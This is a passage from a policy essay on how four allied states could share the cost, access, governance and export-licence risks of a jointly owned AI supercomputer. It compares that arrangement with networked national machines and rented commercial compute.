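An hour of computing costs no more without a central payer. If the Union paid half of this machine, D would owe EUR 100 million instead of EUR 200 million, but would get 12.5 million GPU-hours a year instead of 25 million. But if the four allies had only EUR 1 billion between them and no central payer, they could afford only about 15,000 GPUs, and D's researchers could never run a job on 30,000.

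### When the host cuts power or access

If electricity ran short in A, its government might halve the machine's power for three months. The machine would normally provide 62.5 million GPU-hours in that time, of which 37.5 million belong to B, C and D. At half power, it would provide about 31.25 million. If all four allies split the loss in proportion to their shares, B, C and D would lose 18.75 million hours because of a decision they had no say in.

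The contract could make the host absorb the loss first. A would get no computing time for those three months, and the partners would get everything the machine produced. They would still be 6.25 million hours short, which A would repay later from its own share. This rule would give a host government good reason to look for electricity savings elsewhere.

A deliberate refusal of access is harder to deal with. If A locks out B's researchers after a political quarrel, B can withhold the EUR 30 million a year it pays towards running costs. That is weak pressure, because B has already spent EUR 450 million on hardware it cannot remove. B could go to arbitration, but its researchers need computing time before a ruling is likely.

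A deposit would help more. Before the purchase, A could place money with a bank in another country, and the bank would pay B if an independent auditor confirmed that A had refused access for, say, thirty days. The deposit would have to be large, because B would need EUR 187.5 million to replace a year's share if commercial computing costs EUR 2.50 per GPU-hour.

The allies could also lease the machine instead of buying it. B would then pay roughly EUR 120 million a year plus interest, and could stop paying if it lost access. The leasing company would take on that risk and charge for it, probably heavily if the host had a reputation for unreliability.

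Another protection is to build two machines, one in A and one in B, so that each host depends on the other. This gives both governments a reason to keep their commitments, but it halves the largest job that the allies can run in one place.

### When a member leaves

C does the most damage if it leaves just before the allies sign the purchase contract. The others must then find EUR 400 million or buy a smaller machine. If they split C's share in proportion to their own shares, D's bill rises from EUR 200 million to EUR 250 million and A's from EUR 800 million to EUR 1 billion.

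To prevent this, the allies could pay the purchase money into a blocked account before they open the tender. Leicht proposes something similar for the much larger coalition, with each member irrevocably committing most of its money, staff and infrastructure in advance. Reaching agreement on this will be difficult. EU governments were late with their commitments for the AI Gigafactories, even though they had a common law and a deadline.

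C's departure matters much less after the purchase. Suppose C leaves after two years, stops paying and gives up its computing time. The others must cover EUR 20 million a year in running costs, but they gain 50 million GPU-hours a year. They pay EUR 0.40 per GPU-hour, a quarter of the full cost, because C has already paid for its part of the hardware.

The same arithmetic gives the other members a financial reason to expel one. Petropoulos and colleagues reasonably want a power to expel members for serious breaches, such as passing on technology without permission, but the remaining members should not profit from using it. If the allies write off the hardware evenly over five years, C's part is still worth EUR 180 million after two years. An expelled member could receive that sum, minus any damages, while a member that left by choice would receive nothing.

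C's departure also changes how the votes are split. A then holds 50 of the 100 votes, B 37.5 and D 12.5. With a threshold of 60, nothing can pass without A, so the host gains a veto. A new member that bought C's share would restore the balance.

### American chips and export licences

All these arrangements work only if the allies can buy the chips. Nvidia and AMD are both American companies, so buying from both would not protect a coalition if the US government restricted sales. Leicht thinks such restrictions would be easy to enforce, because the government already has the legal powers and the supply of advanced chips depends heavily on one American firm.

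Leicht's answer is that the coalition could threaten to restrict key supplies if the United States stopped selling it chips. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that goes with them. Nvidia needs both, so it would have a reason to lobby the US government on the coalition's behalf. Leicht calls this a very risky bet, because it uses up leverage that the same countries might need for access to American models. The coalition could restrict memory chips only if South Korea joined, which Leicht considers unlikely, but the lithography machines come from inside the EU.

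The allies probably wouldn't need such a threat to build a modest shared machine. Leicht's project would require about three million advanced chips, a hundred times as many as the four allies are buying, and it would openly try to match American developers. A research machine with 30,000 GPUs gives Washington much less to worry about. If the United States refused licences later, the installed chips would keep working, but the allies might be unable to get spare parts or a successor machine.

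Sharing adds a licensing problem that a national buyer does not have, because a licence can restrict who uses the chips as well as who buys them. If the US government distrusts D, it may refuse the licence for everyone or require A to keep D's researchers off the machine. The allies should therefore settle the licence terms before anyone pays, and agree to refund any member those terms exclude.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would include the United States, which makes a refusal less likely but would give Washington a say inside the group on top of its control over the chips. Many possible allies have already accepted American leadership in a looser form. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in June 2026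 after initial opposition from France. According to Brookings, countries make such choices partly because the middle powers have built no comparable framework of their own.

### Secret and military work

A defence ministry will hesitate to run secret work on a computer in another country, where foreign technicians can reach the hardware. The allies may also disagree about what the computer should be used for. EuroHPC's members can at least rely on a shared law governing access, although that law no longer describes EuroHPC's focus as civilian.

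The simplest solution is to keep the shared machine civilian by contract and do secret work at home. If that is unacceptable, the allies can separate part of the machine and give it its own network and security-cleared staff. Setting aside 3,000 of the 30,000 GPUs would remove 25 million GPU-hours a year from ordinary use, as much as D's whole share. The ministries that want this section should pay for it and count its time, including idle hours, against their national shares.

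A right to computing time still does not settle who may keep a copy of a trained model, and a highly capable model may be more sensitive than any data used to train it. Petropoulos and colleagues propose giving full members access to the most sensitive systems and limiting partial members to less sensitive research and to products that run in the cloud. This is sensible for a laboratory with its own models, but on a machine whose members each run their own projects, it would be simpler to let each project keep its results and to write separate rules for anything the members train together.

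### Slow procurement

Slowness is a serious objection to almost any public supercomputer project. In June 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in AI Gigafactories. By December, the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The EU did not open its call for gigafactory bids until July 2026.

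By one estimate, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about USD 550 million over its lifetime, more than doubling its electricity price would. Most of that is lost or postponed revenue, so the figure does not apply directly to a public research machine. A delay before the order may bring faster chips for the same money, but a delay after delivery has no such benefit. If the four allies' machine sat in boxes for a year, they would lose about a fifth of its useful life, or EUR 300 million of the purchase price.

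How long a shared computer takes to set up may depend more on where it is built than on how many governments are involved. LUMI's nine or ten partners signed a supply contract as quickly after choosing a host as Germany did for JUPITER. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

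This suggests that allies could easily improve on EuroHPC by making the date by which a site must have power a condition of bidding. The six criteria that the Council of the European Union listed for choosing a host include cost, experience and infrastructure, but no such date. Allies would also have more sites to choose from. Canada and Finland both do well in the ranking by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but EuroHPC could use only the Finnish site.

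### One training run on everybody's machine

As with JUPITER, the four allies would find it hard to reserve the whole machine for one large training run, because many projects share its time.

The allies could solve this problem with a clause in the founding contract that has each of them give up a quarter of its hours in a particular year. The group could then use all 30,000 GPUs for three months. D would contribute 6.25 million GPU-hours to a run of 62.5 million, which would otherwise take all of its hours for two and a half years. The shared pre-training that Abecassis and colleagues propose makes most sense for a run like this. D would get a general model that it could not realistically train alone, and could adapt it to its own language or industries.

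Everyone else who uses the machine would face delays. A climate group may have to wait three months, and a doctoral student may miss a deadline. Using half the machine for six months would disrupt them less, but the model would be finished three months later. The allies would also have to choose a team, and A will probably prefer its own. The allies are more likely to accept the clause before the machine opens, when no researcher has yet lost time because of it.

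Petropoulos and colleagues avoid the conflict because their laboratory would use the computers for its own programmes and rent out any spare capacity. Leicht would go further and take public supercomputers away from the researchers who now use them. Using these and rented chips while the coalition built its own sites would cost about USD 25 billion. Both plans give up what most attracts a research ministry to EuroHPC, a fixed number of hours to award as it likes. Members of such a laboratory would instead own part of its results.

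### A shared machine, a network or rented time

Allies can share computing power without owning a machine together. Each can buy its own and exchange time with the others, or they can jointly rent time from companies.

| | One shared machine | Network of national machines | Joint purchase of commercial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the hardware | The group | Each state | A company |
| Largest single job | The whole machine, if the owners agree | Usually the largest national machine | Whatever the seller will reserve |
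| Likely wait | About three years, judging by LUMI and JUPITER | Short, if the machines already exist | Months, if companies have spare capacity |
| Main danger | The host withholds access | Members offer too little, or only old machines | Prices rise, or the seller's government intervenes |
| Cost of leaving | High | Low | Low once the contract ends |

Renting is the easiest way to begin, and it may be cheaper than owning. At EUR 2.50 per GPU-hour, EUR 2 billion buys 800 million hours. For the same money, the four allies' own machine provides 1.25 billion hours over five years. Owning is therefore cheaper only if they use more than 64% of those hours, and that threshold would rise if rental prices fell.

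That condition may be hard to meet. Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, doubts that many of the governments now buying AI computing know what they want to do with it. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers have a better chance of leading in adopting frontier AI than in developing it. A government that agrees with them needs computing power mainly to run and adapt existing models, and it can rent that power in small amounts as demand grows.

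The allies' EUR 2 billion would, however, cover less than two months' rent on a frontier scale, given that Anthropic pays USD 1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus cluster, according to Leicht. If the seller is American, a joint contract gets the allies a better price but leaves them just as dependent.

A network suits governments that have already bought machines or insist on hosting one. Futurium's *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a contribution to a European Commission forum, proposes linking EuroHPC's supercomputers, the AI Factories and national systems. It argues that without these links, a shortage of computing time could lead each country to keep its capacity to itself. A network also limits the damage if one member refuses the others access, because they still have their own machines and can refuse it time in return.

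The members would need an exchange rate for computing time. If a GPU in Canada does twice as much work as one in Finland, a Finnish team should give two hours of GPU time at home for each hour it uses in Canada. The members would also need to limit how much computing time a country can owe, because one that keeps borrowing and never lends is receiving a subsidy. A very large training run would still work best at a single big site, as it would with a Gigafactory spread over several countries.

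Europe and Canada are the most likely to try this first, since Canada is already open to linking its planned supercomputer to EuroHPC's. At their summit in October 2026, Canada and the European Union (2026) promised joint work on "trusted and sovereign cloud and compute infrastructure". McLauchlan reports that they also agreed to take the first steps towards a new transatlantic data cable. About 80% of Canada's internet traffic passes through the United States, so without a direct link, a network of Canadian and European machines would still depend partly on American territory.
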